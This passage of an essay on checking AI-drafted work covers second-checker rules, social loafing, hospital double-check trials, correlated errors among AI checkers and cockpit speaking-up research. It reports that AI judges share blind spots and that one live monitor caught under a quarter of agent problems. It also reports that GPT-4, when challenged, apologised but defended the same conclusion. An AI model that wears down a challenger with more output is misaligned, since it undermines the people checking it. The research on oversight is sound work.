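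The comparison provides very little evidence about which rule is safer, because it counts the errors that units reported, not the errors they made. The odds of reporting five or more errors were 14.5 times as high for units in northern Italy as for those in the south and islands, and almost five times as high for units with electronic reporting systems as for those without. These units seem more likely to be recording more of their mistakes than to be making so many more. Massenzi and colleagues did not adjust the comparison of checking rules for either factor. Only nine of the 24 units with no second check reported five or more errors, a much lower share than among units that checked high-risk drugs. If the figures measured safety, they would imply that checking nothing is safer than checking high-risk drugs.

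### Whether control backfires

People may resent a checking rule even when it covers everyone, and may put less effort into their work because of it. The argument so far rests on the assumption that they mind a check only when it singles them out.

The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld made the best-known case that controlling people can make them give less in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). In their experiment, one player received 120 points and decided how many to give to a partner, who got two points for every point given. The partner first chose whether to require a small minimum or leave the amount open. If players were purely selfish, they would give as little as possible, and requiring a minimum would always benefit the partner. Many players instead gave less when their partner required a minimum than when their partner trusted them, and partners who set a low minimum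 ended up with fewer points on average. Many players said they had taken the minimum as a sign of distrust.

Falk and Kosfeld also ran a version in which they set the minimum themselves instead of leaving the choice to the partner. Players in that version gave more than players whose partner had chosen to impose the same minimum. So the damage seems to have come mainly from the partner's decision and what it implied, and much less from the restriction. This favours routine checking, because an author has less reason to resent a colleague who had no choice about checking their work.

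The experiment differs from office work in three ways. It tested a minimum, which limits what people can do, whereas a check lets them write what they like and applies only to the result. The players were strangers, with no reputation to protect after the session. A workplace rule is also rarely as impersonal as an experimenter's, because someone in the company has to introduce it.

The signal model also applies to the manager who introduces a checking rule. Suppose 10% of managers distrust their teams and would always introduce one, while few other managers would. A team whose manager introduces the rule can then reasonably suspect that it is distrusted. If every team in the company gets the rule on the same day, no team can conclude anything about itself. A rule introduced in one department the week after an embarrassing error will look like a punishment, however neutral the wording. After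 such an error, a company would do better to wait a few weeks and introduce the rule everywhere, checking the most urgent documents in the meantime.

### Who should introduce the rule

A rule from management has authority, but new employees also learn what is normal by watching their colleagues. *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) compared the influence of superiors and colleagues in an online experiment in the UK. Participants imagined being new at a consulting firm and unsure how to write a market analysis. Depending on the version, they read that their superior or their colleagues usually asked an AI tool or a senior analyst for advice. In the story, they then followed this example or went against it, and the client disliked the result. Participants rated how much they would regret the decision.

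They expected to feel more regret after going against the norm. It made no significant difference whether a superior or colleagues had set the example, although the researchers had predicted more regret when it was a superior.

This is weak evidence for a decision about checking, because the norm in the story was about using AI, and the participants reported the regret they imagined feeling about a choice the story had made for them. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that superiors and colleagues matter equally, but it gives an employer no reason to rely on only one of them.

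Kornowicz and colleagues also distinguish what people see others do from what they think others approve of. A policy document affects only what people think others approve of. If a memo requires checks but a new analyst never sees anybody make one, the analyst will probably conclude that colleagues don't follow the rule. Making routine checks visible therefore helps. For example, each client document could end with a line naming the person who compared its figures with their sources.

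Senior managers should issue the rule, because only they can apply it to every team and set aside the time. They should also be among the first to have their own work checked. If the head of department in the analyst's company had sent the quarterly report for a check before praising it, nobody would have had to contradict the praise. Respected colleagues can help by doing their own checks openly and treating questions about their work as ordinary. In the Swiss survey, 80% of the nurses said that good double-checking was very important to their nursing leaders, but only 48% said it was very important to the leading physicians. Most of the nurses believed in the practice anyway, which suggests that the support of leaders close to the work may be enough.

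### A model rule

For a department like the imaginary one, the rule could read:

Before any document goes to a client, someone other than its author compares its figures with their sources. Each week a script picks 5% of all other documents for the same check. Anyone may add a document to the week's list without giving a reason, and the list does not show how a document got there. These rules apply to everyone's work, including directors', whether or not they used AI.

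In the first sentence, the type of document triggers the check because client documents carry most of the risk and enough people write them that the rule singles no one out. The sentence requires a comparison with the sources so that a quick reread or a click on "approve" doesn't count.

A script selects the outputs to check each week, so the checker doesn't have to explain why a particular person's work was chosen. The 5% sample is small enough to be manageable and can rise if checkers keep finding errors.

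If people can add documents to the list, the analyst can act on a doubt without confronting the author. They don't have to give a reason, because requiring one would discourage people who have only a hunch. The list doesn't show which documents were added and which were drawn, so an author can't take a check as a sign that somebody complained.

The rule names directors because people will otherwise assume directors are exempt, and because errors in their documents tend to do the most damage. It also covers work done without AI, because a rule that applied only to AI-assisted work would give people another reason to hide their use of AI.

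## Keeping the second check independent of the first

An organisation can require a second reader for every client document, but that reader may miss the same errors as the author, or read less carefully because somebody has already reviewed it. How much the second check adds depends largely on what the checker knows beforehand. In an independent check, the checker reaches an answer before seeing the first person's or the AI's, while in a primed check they already know the answer they are supposed to confirm. For example, a checker who is asked "Can you confirm that returns fell 12%?" is primed. Asking "What happened to returns last quarter?" keeps the check independent, as long as the checker hasn't read the report.

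### How much a second checker adds

If each of two checkers misses a share *m* of all errors, and their misses have correlation *r*, then the share that both miss is:

both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

When *r* is 0, an error that one checker misses is no more or less likely to be missed by the other. When *r* is 1, they miss exactly the same errors, so the formula reduces to *m* and the second checker catches no additional errors.

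| Each checker misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| 20% | 1 | 20% |
| 40% | 0 | 16% |
| 40% | 0.25 | 22% |

The miss rate in the last row is higher than the 20% for a single careful checker. Two people can get this result if each makes half the usual effort because the other is also checking.

An employer therefore has to keep *r* low and stop *m* from rising. Hiding the first checker's answer from the second lowers *r*, but only up to a point, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. In the earlier example with obvious and subtle errors, the two checkers' misses had a correlation of 0.64, although neither had seen the other's answers.

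### Sharing a task makes people check less

Psychologists use the term "social loafing" for working less hard on a task because someone else shares responsibility for it. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey looked for it among 36 people, nearly all students, who ran a simulated chemical plant. One of their tasks was to watch an automated system diagnose the state of reaction chambers, and they could check each diagnosis by clicking to see the raw data. Some worked alone. The others met a partner at the next workstation, who they understood was watching the same system, and were told that only the team's result would count.

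People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while people with a partner checked 85. Each pair covered 125 between them, which was not significantly more than one person alone. Two people who each checked 112 independently would have covered about 137 by the formula. Two who each checked 85 independently would have covered about 119, so the partners were not skipping the same diagnoses more often than chance. The pairs lost most of their advantage because both members checked less.

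People with a partner may not have realised they were checking less, since they rated their motivation about as highly as people working alone did. The gap widened during the 48-minute session, as those working alone checked slightly more and those with a partner slightly less.

The automated system never failed in that experiment, so the experiment measured how many checks people made but not how many errors they caught. Cymek's next paper, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), reports two experiments that measured both. People who shared the monitoring with a partner made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair's combined result was no better than one person's. However, pairs who expected individual feedback on their performance afterwards checked about as well as people working alone, and for them having a second person helped.

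Individual feedback gives a pair back the responsibility that sharing the task took away, which is probably easier than making someone feel more responsible than they did before. Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference in the experiments, perhaps because a person working alone already knows that any missed error is theirs. The employer should record what each checker found separately and tell each of them how they did, which isn't possible if a document carries only a joint approval.

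Adding a third or fourth checker can make checking less reliable. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who assumed that each extra person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Under that assumption, crews of two or three are more reliable than one person, but the benefit shrinks as the crew grows, and a large enough crew is less reliable than someone working alone.

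### Checking after someone else

In offices the second check usually comes after the first, so the second checker can see how good the first check was. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes an experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. Second checkers who saw that the first was making almost no mistakes checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

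*Lean back or lean in?* tested whether people do the same with a machine. The researchers asked 42 students to look for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. Some students were led to believe that an industrial robot had inspected the boards first and marked the defects in red, while the others got unmarked boards. The images were blurred except for a small square that the students moved with the mouse, so the researchers knew where each student looked and for how long.

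The robot marked the first 240 images perfectly but missed five defects in the last 80. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, and students working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups uncovered about the same area of each board and spent about the same time on it. The researchers suggest that students in the robot group looked at the boards without fully taking in what they saw.

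The difference was only just statistically significant, and it may instead have arisen because students who had seen 91 defects already marked had less practice at finding them unaided. Even so, the result should worry anyone who plans to monitor checkers by logging whether they opened the spreadsheet and how long they kept it open, because the students with the robot looked as diligent as the rest on both measures.

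Talking to each other during the check also seems to make it less accurate. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes to spot misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Accuracy was also higher for matching one piece of information against another than for tasks that required critical analysis. Interruptions made no measurable difference. Everyone worked in pairs, so the experiment can't show whether a second person was worth having.

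The model rule in the last section asks someone to compare the figures in a client document with their sources, so the check isn't fully independent because the checker can see the author's figures. For the numbers that matter most, the author could send a copy with those figures blanked out and ask the checker to fill them in from the spreadsheet. A colleague asked to work out the returns figure also can't tell whether anybody doubts it, whereas one asked "Can you confirm the 12%?" may wonder what is wrong with it.

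### What hospitals found

Nurses seldom carry out double-checks of medication as written, although hospitals have required them for decades and they are the obvious practice to copy. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a study that observed 298 nurses giving more than 5,100 doses at a children's hospital, where policy required an independent double-check for nearly 70% of the doses. Nurses checked independently 1% of the time, and in 93% of checks they shared information as they went along. The study found no association between double-checking and fewer or less serious errors.

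Since almost all of those checks were primed, they can't show whether independent ones work. An earlier review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2019), covered 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors. Of the three studies it rated as good, one found fewer errors with double-checks, another found no association, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. Only three of the 13 studies explained whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

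The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US body that advises hospitals, objected to the conclusion readers might draw from this. *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* argues for using independent double checks judiciously instead of dropping them. The objection was fair at the time, because a shortage of good studies doesn't show that the checks fail.

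In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), Westbrook and colleagues report a trial in which 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave drugs with planted errors in two-hour simulations. Each nurse worked under both single checking and independent double-checking, in random order. The nurses caught 66.3% of the errors when checking alone (95% confidence interval 60.9 to 71.4) and 77.7% when double-checking independently (72.9 to 81.9).

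That is a real but modest improvement. A nurse working alone missed about 34%, so two nurses whose misses were unrelated should have missed only 11%. They missed 22%. Under the formula, that would happen if their misses had a correlation of about 0.5, or if each nurse missed about 47% instead of 34% because a colleague was also checking. Both effects probably contributed.

The benefit of an independent double-check depended heavily on experience. Nurses with at least five years' experience caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% with a double-check. Those with less experience caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% with one, a drop small enough to be chance. If the drop was real, they must have been trying less hard when paired, because even two people who always miss the same errors should together catch as many as one. The trial showed direct signs of this, with less experienced nurses detecting 26%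 more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

Double-checking also took five extra minutes for each set of drugs, and according to Westbrook, nurses overwhelmingly said that truly independent checks weren't feasible on a busy ward. Westbrook therefore wants hospitals to end mandatory double-checks and let nurses decide when to double-check. After a US children's intensive care unit stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk drugs, its staff recorded no rise in errors, length of stay or deaths over 40 months and 4,417 children.

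Offices should take this evidence seriously, but they should keep the second check compulsory rather than leave the decision to individuals. Hospitals have other safeguards, such as barcode scanning and electronic records, that catch some of the errors a second nurse would have caught. Few offices have anything similar for AI-drafted reports. Making the check optional would also bring back the awkwardness that made junior nurses in New Zealand hesitate to ask senior ones for a check. It would be better to require the check for far fewer outputs, so that people have time to do it independently. Zhao and colleagues point out that a documented double-check may have been anything from independent verification to a quick confirmation, so a signature doesn't show that the check was independent.

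### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People can also make their own check of an AI output independent by writing down an answer before they look at the AI's. In the online training module *Judge first, then ask*, the person notes their answer and how sure they are of it, then asks the AI without revealing that answer. They move on if the two answers agree, and otherwise consult the underlying source or a colleague.

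The module advises against arguing with the AI in the same chat. It cites a study of 72 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group working on a business problem with GPT-4. When they fact-checked or challenged its conclusions, it typically apologised, supplied more supporting analysis and reached the same conclusion. Someone who gives in at that point has been worn down by more output from the system they were trying to check.

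*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of keeping human and AI answers separate. It used ten existing datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people, on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous, a video was fake or an offender would be rearrested. It compared the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's recommendation and makes the final decision, with one in which the person and the AI answer separately. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides.

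The alternative was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 on average (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). Berger and colleagues simulated this way of working. They took answers that people had given without AI and calculated the results of combining them with the AI's answers and with each other.

They also give a formula for the expected accuracy. If people are right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and nobody's mistakes are related, then:

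accuracy = ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong and the second person sides with the first person. The third covers cases where the first person is wrong and the second person sides with the AI. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, the final answer is right 92.8% of the time, which is better than either alone. The second person has to decide 26% of cases. In another 2%, the first person and the AI make the same mistake, so the case never reaches the second person.

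In practice, people's mistakes and the AI's are related, which affects whether keeping their answers separate helps. Compared with giving people the AI's advice, keeping the answers separate raised accuracy by 10.4 points when the AI was right, as it was 77% of the time, and lowered it by 11.9 points when the AI was wrong. The second person rejected a wrong AI answer in only 47% of disagreements, presumably because cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. People who saw the AI's advice kept their own correct answer in 80% of such disagreements, but this doesn't show that they were good at spotting bad advice, because they rarely changed their minds. They also kept their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time when the AI was right.

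So the procedure improves overall accuracy mainly by getting people to accept good AI answers, and it is worse at stopping bad ones. Whether it is worth using depends on what the employer most wants to avoid. It is worth using for sorting customer reviews, but may not be for approving loan refusals, where a wrong AI answer does far more harm than a delay.

These were also mostly judgments that couldn't be checked against a source. When a source exists, people should settle a disagreement by checking it rather than asking for a second opinion. If the analyst estimates from memory that returns rose, and the AI report gives a 12% fall, they can find the answer in the spreadsheet, and a colleague's opinion would add little.

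It is less clear how much people gain from answering first if they then decide alone. *Judge first, then ask* recommends the habit based on the ten datasets, but in at least two of them, those on fake videos and rearrests, people in the less accurate arrangement also answered before seeing the AI's answer, then decided alone whether to change theirs. The improvement in those datasets must have come from the second person.

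An experiment by Agudo and colleagues provides better support. Its 150 participants used a simulated AI, and the only difference between groups was whether they made their own judgement before or after seeing its advice. Those who judged first were nearly twice as likely to be right when the AI was wrong, but did worse when it was right. Answering first therefore makes sense where AI errors would be serious, but wastes time on routine summaries. It also requires people who can judge the work reasonably well themselves. In one of Berger's datasets, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right only 51% of the time, and consulting a second person of the same ability was sometimes worse than seeing the AI's answer with an explanation.

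Berger and colleagues found that the weakest performers gained most from separate answers (8 points, compared with 1.9 for the strongest). They also found that a weak performer paired with a strong one gained 17 points over working with AI advice. Only about a third of cases need the second person, so an employer can reserve its most experienced people for those cases.

### Using a second AI as the checker

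A second AI system is a tempting alternative to a second person because it is cheap, it is available at any hour, and nobody has to worry about annoying it or looking ignorant. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* that some UK business leaders already use one AI to fact-check another. They have reason to want some kind of check, since 56% of the leaders in the same research had made a major decision based on an AI insight that later proved wrong or misleading.

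AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree with each other when both are wrong, especially if they share a developer or are each more accurate. Better models may therefore be less useful as checks on one another. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), two models judging the same claims had an error correlation of about 0.25, and both accepted 13.3% of the false claims. If that correlation holds for the false claims alone, each model accepted roughly 29% of them, and two models making independent errors at that rate would both have accepted only about 8%.

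Buying the second model from another company may not help much. The 2025 study found lower correlations between models from different developers, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judged the quality of answers, those from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same one. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, mixing model families lowered the correlation but did not remove the blind spot. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI built for grading and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the other system's confident errors. Some of those apparent errors may have been cases on which human graders disagree.

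*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. Some of this correlation doesn't come from shared flaws, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The reported correlations therefore shouldn't be used in the formula for missed errors.

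A second model can still find issues that the first misses. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), one review of a piece of code by the same model found 15 issues and a review by a different model found six, with only four in common. Changing the model also produced more new findings than changing the instructions. But both reviewers may overlook the same problem, and comparing their findings can't reveal it.

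The material a checking AI is given seems to matter more than who made the AI. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared AI judges that saw the source document with judges that saw only the text to be checked. The worst judge with the source scored 0.775, and the best judge without it scored 0.587. A second AI can verify figures against an attached spreadsheet, but without a source it can only judge whether they are plausible.

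An AI checker may overlook problems that nobody told it to look for. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge in live use, monitoring AI agents that handled transactions. The judge caught well under a quarter of the problems that human reviewers confirmed. The study separates problems visible in a single reply from those that emerge only over a whole conversation. In a quarterly report, the equivalent of the second kind might be a summary in which every number is right but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

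An office that uses both an AI checker and a human one should hide the AI's verdict until the person has finished checking. Otherwise the person is in the same position as the students who received their circuit boards from the robot.

### What each arrangement costs

Suppose it takes ten minutes to check an output against its source or work out one's own answer, and three to confirm an answer a colleague has already found. Suppose also that a person and an AI disagree a third of the time, as they did on average in Berger's datasets, and that an AI checker flags one output in ten.

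| Arrangement | Staff time per 100 outputs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One person checks | 17 hours | Nobody catches what that person misses |
| A second person confirms the result | 22 hours | Likely to repeat the first person's mistakes |
| Two people check independently | 33 hours | Both can miss hard errors, or rely on each other |
| Person and AI answer separately, and a second person settles disagreements | 22 hours | Mistakes they share go through unseen |
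| AI checks against the source, and a person looks at what it flags | 2 hours | Errors the checking AI also makes |

The last arrangement takes so much less work than the others that it makes sense for almost any output with a source, even if it misses a lot. Two independent checks take twice as much work as one, and the hospital trial suggests that they might reduce missed errors by only about a third. They are worth doing for a few outputs, such as the AI laboratory's safety evaluation, and only if each checker expects to be told how they personally did. For other outputs, one person who is clearly responsible may be a better use of time than two who share the job.

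Knowing the AI's answer beforehand does little harm when the checker can verify it at a glance, for example by confirming that a cited report exists or that an account number matches the invoice. This fits McMullan's finding that people are more accurate at matching than at analysis, though the rail experiment didn't involve AI reports. Knowing the answer does more harm when the checker has to choose the evidence. Someone told to confirm the 12% will look for that figure in the spreadsheet and may find it in the column for the wrong quarter, whereas someone asked what happened to returns has to decide which column to use. Seeing the report first also makes omissions harder to notice, so the checker can spend two minutes listing what it should contain before opening it.

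## Raising a doubt and receiving one

A checker who finds an error still has to challenge somebody to get it corrected, and challenges often fail when the two people differ in rank. The junior person may say nothing, speak too vaguely or too late, or speak plainly to someone who isn't listening. Much of the best evidence comes from airliners, because trained people of unequal rank work together in the cockpit and a recorder picks up what they say.

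### Captains and first officers

An airline captain outranks the first officer, but they take turns flying the plane. Whoever isn't flying has to watch for the other's mistakes and point them out. In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the US National Transportation Safety Board examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 that it had attributed at least partly to the crew. It identified 302 errors, of which 70 were failures to monitor or challenge someone else's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 53 of the 70 cases, the error that nobody challenged had helped cause the accident.

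The investigators couldn't tell whether crew members had missed these errors or had noticed them and kept quiet. But the pattern suggests rank mattered. Bad tactical decisions, such as continuing with an unstable landing approach, made up 22% of the original errors but 40% of the unchallenged ones. For mistakes in procedure, such as skipping a checklist, the shares were 31% and 16%. A first officer can mention a forgotten switch without starting an argument, whereas questioning a decision can look like questioning the captain's authority. Many of the bad decisions were failures to act, so there was no obvious moment to object, and the first officer could keep hoping the captain would act.

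Accident records leave out the flights on which a challenge worked. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, studied ordinary flights for NASA. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 flights at three airlines and noted every departure from procedure, however small. He recorded 899, of which the crews corrected or discussed only 18%. When monitoring, captains caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations and first officers caught 12.1%.

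About nine in ten of the deviations had no visible consequence, so the 18% is less serious than it sounds. Dismukes and Berman cite simulator studies in which pilots' most common reason for letting an error pass was that they thought it too minor to mention. A first officer who mentioned everything would also make the cockpit tense. But crews let serious problems pass too. Eleven of the 60 landing approaches were unstable at some point, and the monitoring pilots omitted callouts that their airlines required. Eight of those crews continued past the height at which the rules required them to abandon an unstable approach and landed, although five of the eight had stabilised the plane by 500 feet.

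Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, asked 1,751 airline crew members about times when they could have spoken up. The crew members reported staying silent in half of them. Silence was most common among first officers and pursers, who lead the cabin crew, and least common among captains. The main reasons were fear of damaging a relationship, fear of punishment, and pressure to keep the flight moving. These are recollections, so the true share could be higher or lower. The same thing happens in operating theatres. According to the malpractice insurer CRICO, reviews of claims often find that a colleague had concerns but didn't raise them.

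Accidents also happen when people do speak up. In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) analysed cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents and found that a crew member had voiced a safety concern in all but two. This is compatible with the NTSB's findings, because a crew can mention one danger and overlook another. The count also includes remarks that were vague or came too late. On TWA flight 514, which crashed after flying too low, the first officer said, "I hate the altitude jumping around," but the captain was looking for the ground and didn't respond.

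Crews listened to junior members less than to senior ones. Crews that listened poorly also voiced fewer concerns, although listening explained only about 4% of the variation between accidents. Because every recording ended in an accident, the study can't show how often speaking up prevents one. It does show that an organisation can persuade juniors to speak and still gain nothing because nobody acts on what they say.

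### What airlines teach their crews

Airlines responded with crew resource management (CRM), training that began to appear in the early 1980s and teaches crews to share information, question decisions and use everyone's knowledge. Guidance from the US aviation regulator, as described by the NTSB, sets out three stages. Crews first learn the ideas through lectures, videos and group exercises. They then regularly practise together in a simulator and watch recordings of themselves. Finally, instructors and managers reinforce the habits in everyday flying. The later stages matter because research for the regulator and NASA found that improved attitudes tend to fade without refresher training.

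The NTSB noted that in the simulator stage, the monitoring pilot has nothing to challenge if the flying pilot performs well, so it suggested having the flying pilot make a deliberate mistake. It also wanted captains to practise receiving challenges as well as making them. A company could copy both ideas by having a director present a few junior staff with an AI recommendation that contains a known mistake, which they have to question. The director gets practice in answering, and the juniors see that questioning a director does them no harm.

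Crews also need to know what to say. For *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, Fischer asked 157 US pilots what they would say in eight written scenarios in which the other pilot had made a mistake. Captains mostly gave commands, such as "Turn 30° right." First officers mostly hinted, for example by saying that a storm on the radar looked nasty. First officers were more direct when the danger was greater, but still hinted most often. In dangerous situations, they were less direct about the mistakes that would embarrass the captain most. Pilots from three European countries answered in broadly similar ways, though rank made less difference.

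Fischer then asked 63 pilots to rate different wordings. They rated commands as less effective than statements about what the crew needed to do, such as "I think we need to deviate right about now." Wording that also mentioned the problem or the goal got higher ratings. The pilots didn't find it any less direct, so the higher ratings probably came from the extra information and not from politeness. The ratings are opinions about written sentences, and the pilots rated hints highly too, although real captains can easily miss a hint. Still, the results suggest that a junior person doesn't have to choose between hinting and giving orders.

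If careful wording doesn't work, some crews can use the two-challenge rule. As KevinMD (2013), a blog for doctors, describes it, the monitoring pilot first asks whether the flying pilot is aware of the plane's position. If the flying pilot doesn't acknowledge the question, the monitoring pilot asks again, and takes control if the flying pilot ignores the second challenge too. The rule settles in advance when a junior may act, so a first officer doesn't have to decide in the middle of an emergency that the captain is no longer fit to fly.

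The rule works best when the flying pilot is confused or fixated, because it depends on the pilot not answering. A captain who replies "Okay" and changes nothing has still acknowledged the challenge, so the rule does not apply. In the recordings from Air Canada flight 621, a crew member warned that the plane was low on its approach path and got the reply "Okay". Noort and colleagues classified the warning as ignored. An office version should therefore require a reply that contains evidence, and count "It's fine" as no reply.

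### Whether training changes behaviour

Crew resource management (CRM) has been standard at most airlines for decades, but it is hard to say how much it has achieved. In the accident recordings, crews listened better after about 1981 but voiced fewer concerns. Noort and colleagues suggest that people who are heard the first time may not need to repeat themselves. The changes appeared mainly at airlines from countries where people are less accepting of differences in power. Airlines introduced CRM at different times, and much else about flying changed over the same years, so the comparison is only a rough guide to CRM's effect.

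Hospitals have run more controlled tests. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) covered 14 attempts to make healthcare staff more willing to speak up, with mixed results. In a study by Pian-Smith and colleagues, anaesthetists spoke up more in simulated operations after a workshop, but they knew the simulation would give them chances to do so, and the researchers had expected them to do much better. In one by Thomas and colleagues, staff trained in teamwork asked more questions and were more assertive during a simulated resuscitation than staff without the training.

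In *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room*, Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015) tested a similar workshop in a randomised experiment and found no statistically significant change in behaviour. Only 25% of participants spoke up to a fellow anaesthetist, which suggests that rank isn't the only obstacle. People may be just as reluctant to correct someone who does the same job.

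Training in speaking up can change people's attitudes without changing their behaviour, or the reverse. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe a study by O'Connor and colleagues in which interns watched videos of senior physicians describing their own struggles to be assertive as interns. The interns then felt more positive about speaking up to seniors, but their behaviour in practical exercises didn't improve significantly. Chen, Wu and Kang (2023), in *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up*, found across 11 studies that training improved nurses' speaking up but not their attitude or confidence. Training worked better when it had structured content, several teaching methods and enough time.

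An employer should therefore judge a speaking-up course by how many doubts people raise in the following months and what happens to each one, rather than by how confident they say they feel afterwards. A short workshop is unlikely to work on its own. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway*, which describes a hospital that simplified the steps for raising a concern, concludes that training in communication skills is not enough. Its evidence comes from voluntary surveys, so staff who liked the new system may have been more likely to answer. Even so, a simpler procedure helps everyone who has a doubt, including people who have forgotten the course.

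None of these trials tested how people challenge an AI recommendation, and studies of how teams speak up to or about an AI agent seem to be scarce. The closest evidence comes from interviews in which a recruiting director described having to defend any choice that differed from the AI's. The trials are still relevant, because anyone who doubts an AI output that a director has endorsed has to challenge the director. Challenging the AI itself carries no social risk, but it can't replace raising the doubt with the director, because the consultants who argued with GPT-4 mostly got more arguments for the same conclusion.

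### Asking about an AI output

It is natural to raise a doubt about an AI-drafted report by asking "Are you sure?", but that is a question about the sender's confidence, and they can honestly answer "yes" without having checked anything. It can also make the sender wonder why anyone would doubt them, and people avoid asking questions that threaten someone's standing in this way.

The question "What did we check this against?" is about the output. The sender has to name a source or admit that there isn't one, so the answer is useful to the person asking even if the sender is confident. Saying "we" presents the check as a shared job, which fits the pilots' preference for wording about what the crew needs to do. The question also suits AI outputs especially well, because a sender who didn't write the report can say that nobody has checked it yet without confessing to bad work of their own.

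Wording alone doesn't keep the question from singling someone out. As with the checks themselves, someone has to ask it about every report of a certain kind. Asking every time also solves a problem that the NTSB found in cockpits, where first officers had no clear moment to question something the captain hadn't done. A missing check is also an omission, and if the question always comes just before a report goes to a client, nobody has to decide when to ask.

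Sometimes the answer will be unsatisfactory, and the person asking needs to know what to say next. Dismukes and Berman cite a proposal by Besco (1995) that pilots escalate in four steps: probing, alerting, challenging and an emergency warning. Suppose the analyst has opened the spreadsheet and found that returns rose 3%, while the AI report has them falling 12%. The same steps could then be worded like this:

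| Step | What the analyst says |
|---|---|
| Probe | "What did we check the returns figure against?" |
| Alert | "The spreadsheet shows a 3% rise, and the report has a 12% fall." |
| Challenge | "I think we need to hold the report until we know which is right." |
| Stop | "Please don't send this. The returns figure is wrong." |

The alert gives both numbers because a specific problem is harder to dismiss than a general worry. Dismukes and Berman similarly suggest that pilots could say "20 knots fast" instead of just calling the approach unstable. They think this would make it easier to frame a challenge, especially for first officers. People can also skip steps. If the report is about to go to a client and the analyst already has the right number, it makes no sense to begin with a question.

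### Questioning a director

Suppose the retail company asked an AI system to choose between two couriers, and the system recommended the cheaper one. The logistics director opens a meeting by calling the recommendation excellent and announcing that the company will sign the contract on Friday.

A junior buyer asks, "What did we check the delivery times against?" The director replies that the AI had all the data. "I looked at the July records," the buyer says, "and the recommendation leaves out about 40 late deliveries. I think we need to look at those before we sign." The director says it will be fine. "That's the second time I've raised it," the buyer answers, "so under our rule the contract waits until operations has looked at the records." The director says, "All right, that's what the rule is for. Thank you. Can operations tell us by Thursday?"

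The buyer never calls the director careless or the AI unreliable. The buyer would have asked the same first question about any recommendation of this kind. The second remark adds evidence and a reason to act before Friday. When the director gives no evidence in return, the buyer relies on the company's two-challenge rule. Under that rule, a junior can pause a decision but can't take it over the way a pilot would take the controls. Someone in operations looks at the records, and the director still chooses the courier.

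Operations may find that the late deliveries had nothing to do with the cheaper courier. The company can then sign on Friday as planned, having lost an hour or so. The exchange would have gone much worse if the director had first heard of the rule in the meeting. Directors need to agree to the rule beforehand, and it helps if the buyer has seen one of them give way.

### When the question becomes a ritual

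A sceptic could object that a question asked every time will soon mean nothing. Someone will ask what the team checked the report against, someone will say "the spreadsheet", and nobody will have opened the file. Observations in cockpits are good evidence for this. Berman saw pilots answer checklist items without looking at the instrument, and Dismukes and Berman suspect that some answers had become automatic. They estimate that about a third of the time, crews missed the routine callout that the plane was 1,000 feet from its target height. Often the pilots waited for an automatic chime to remind them. Dismukes and Berman also worried that crew resource management (CRM) training had become "somewhat pro forma".

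The objection is right about questions that people can answer from habit. One remedy is to ask for something that changes every time. Dismukes and Berman suggest that pilots should respond to a checklist item about cabin pressure by reading out the number on the gauge instead of saying "Checked". In an office, the author could answer "The October returns sheet, cell F12, which shows 4,310." Giving that answer takes a few seconds if they have the sheet open, and anyone can check it afterwards. The author could still invent a number, but most people are much more reluctant to tell a specific lie than to say "yes" without thinking.

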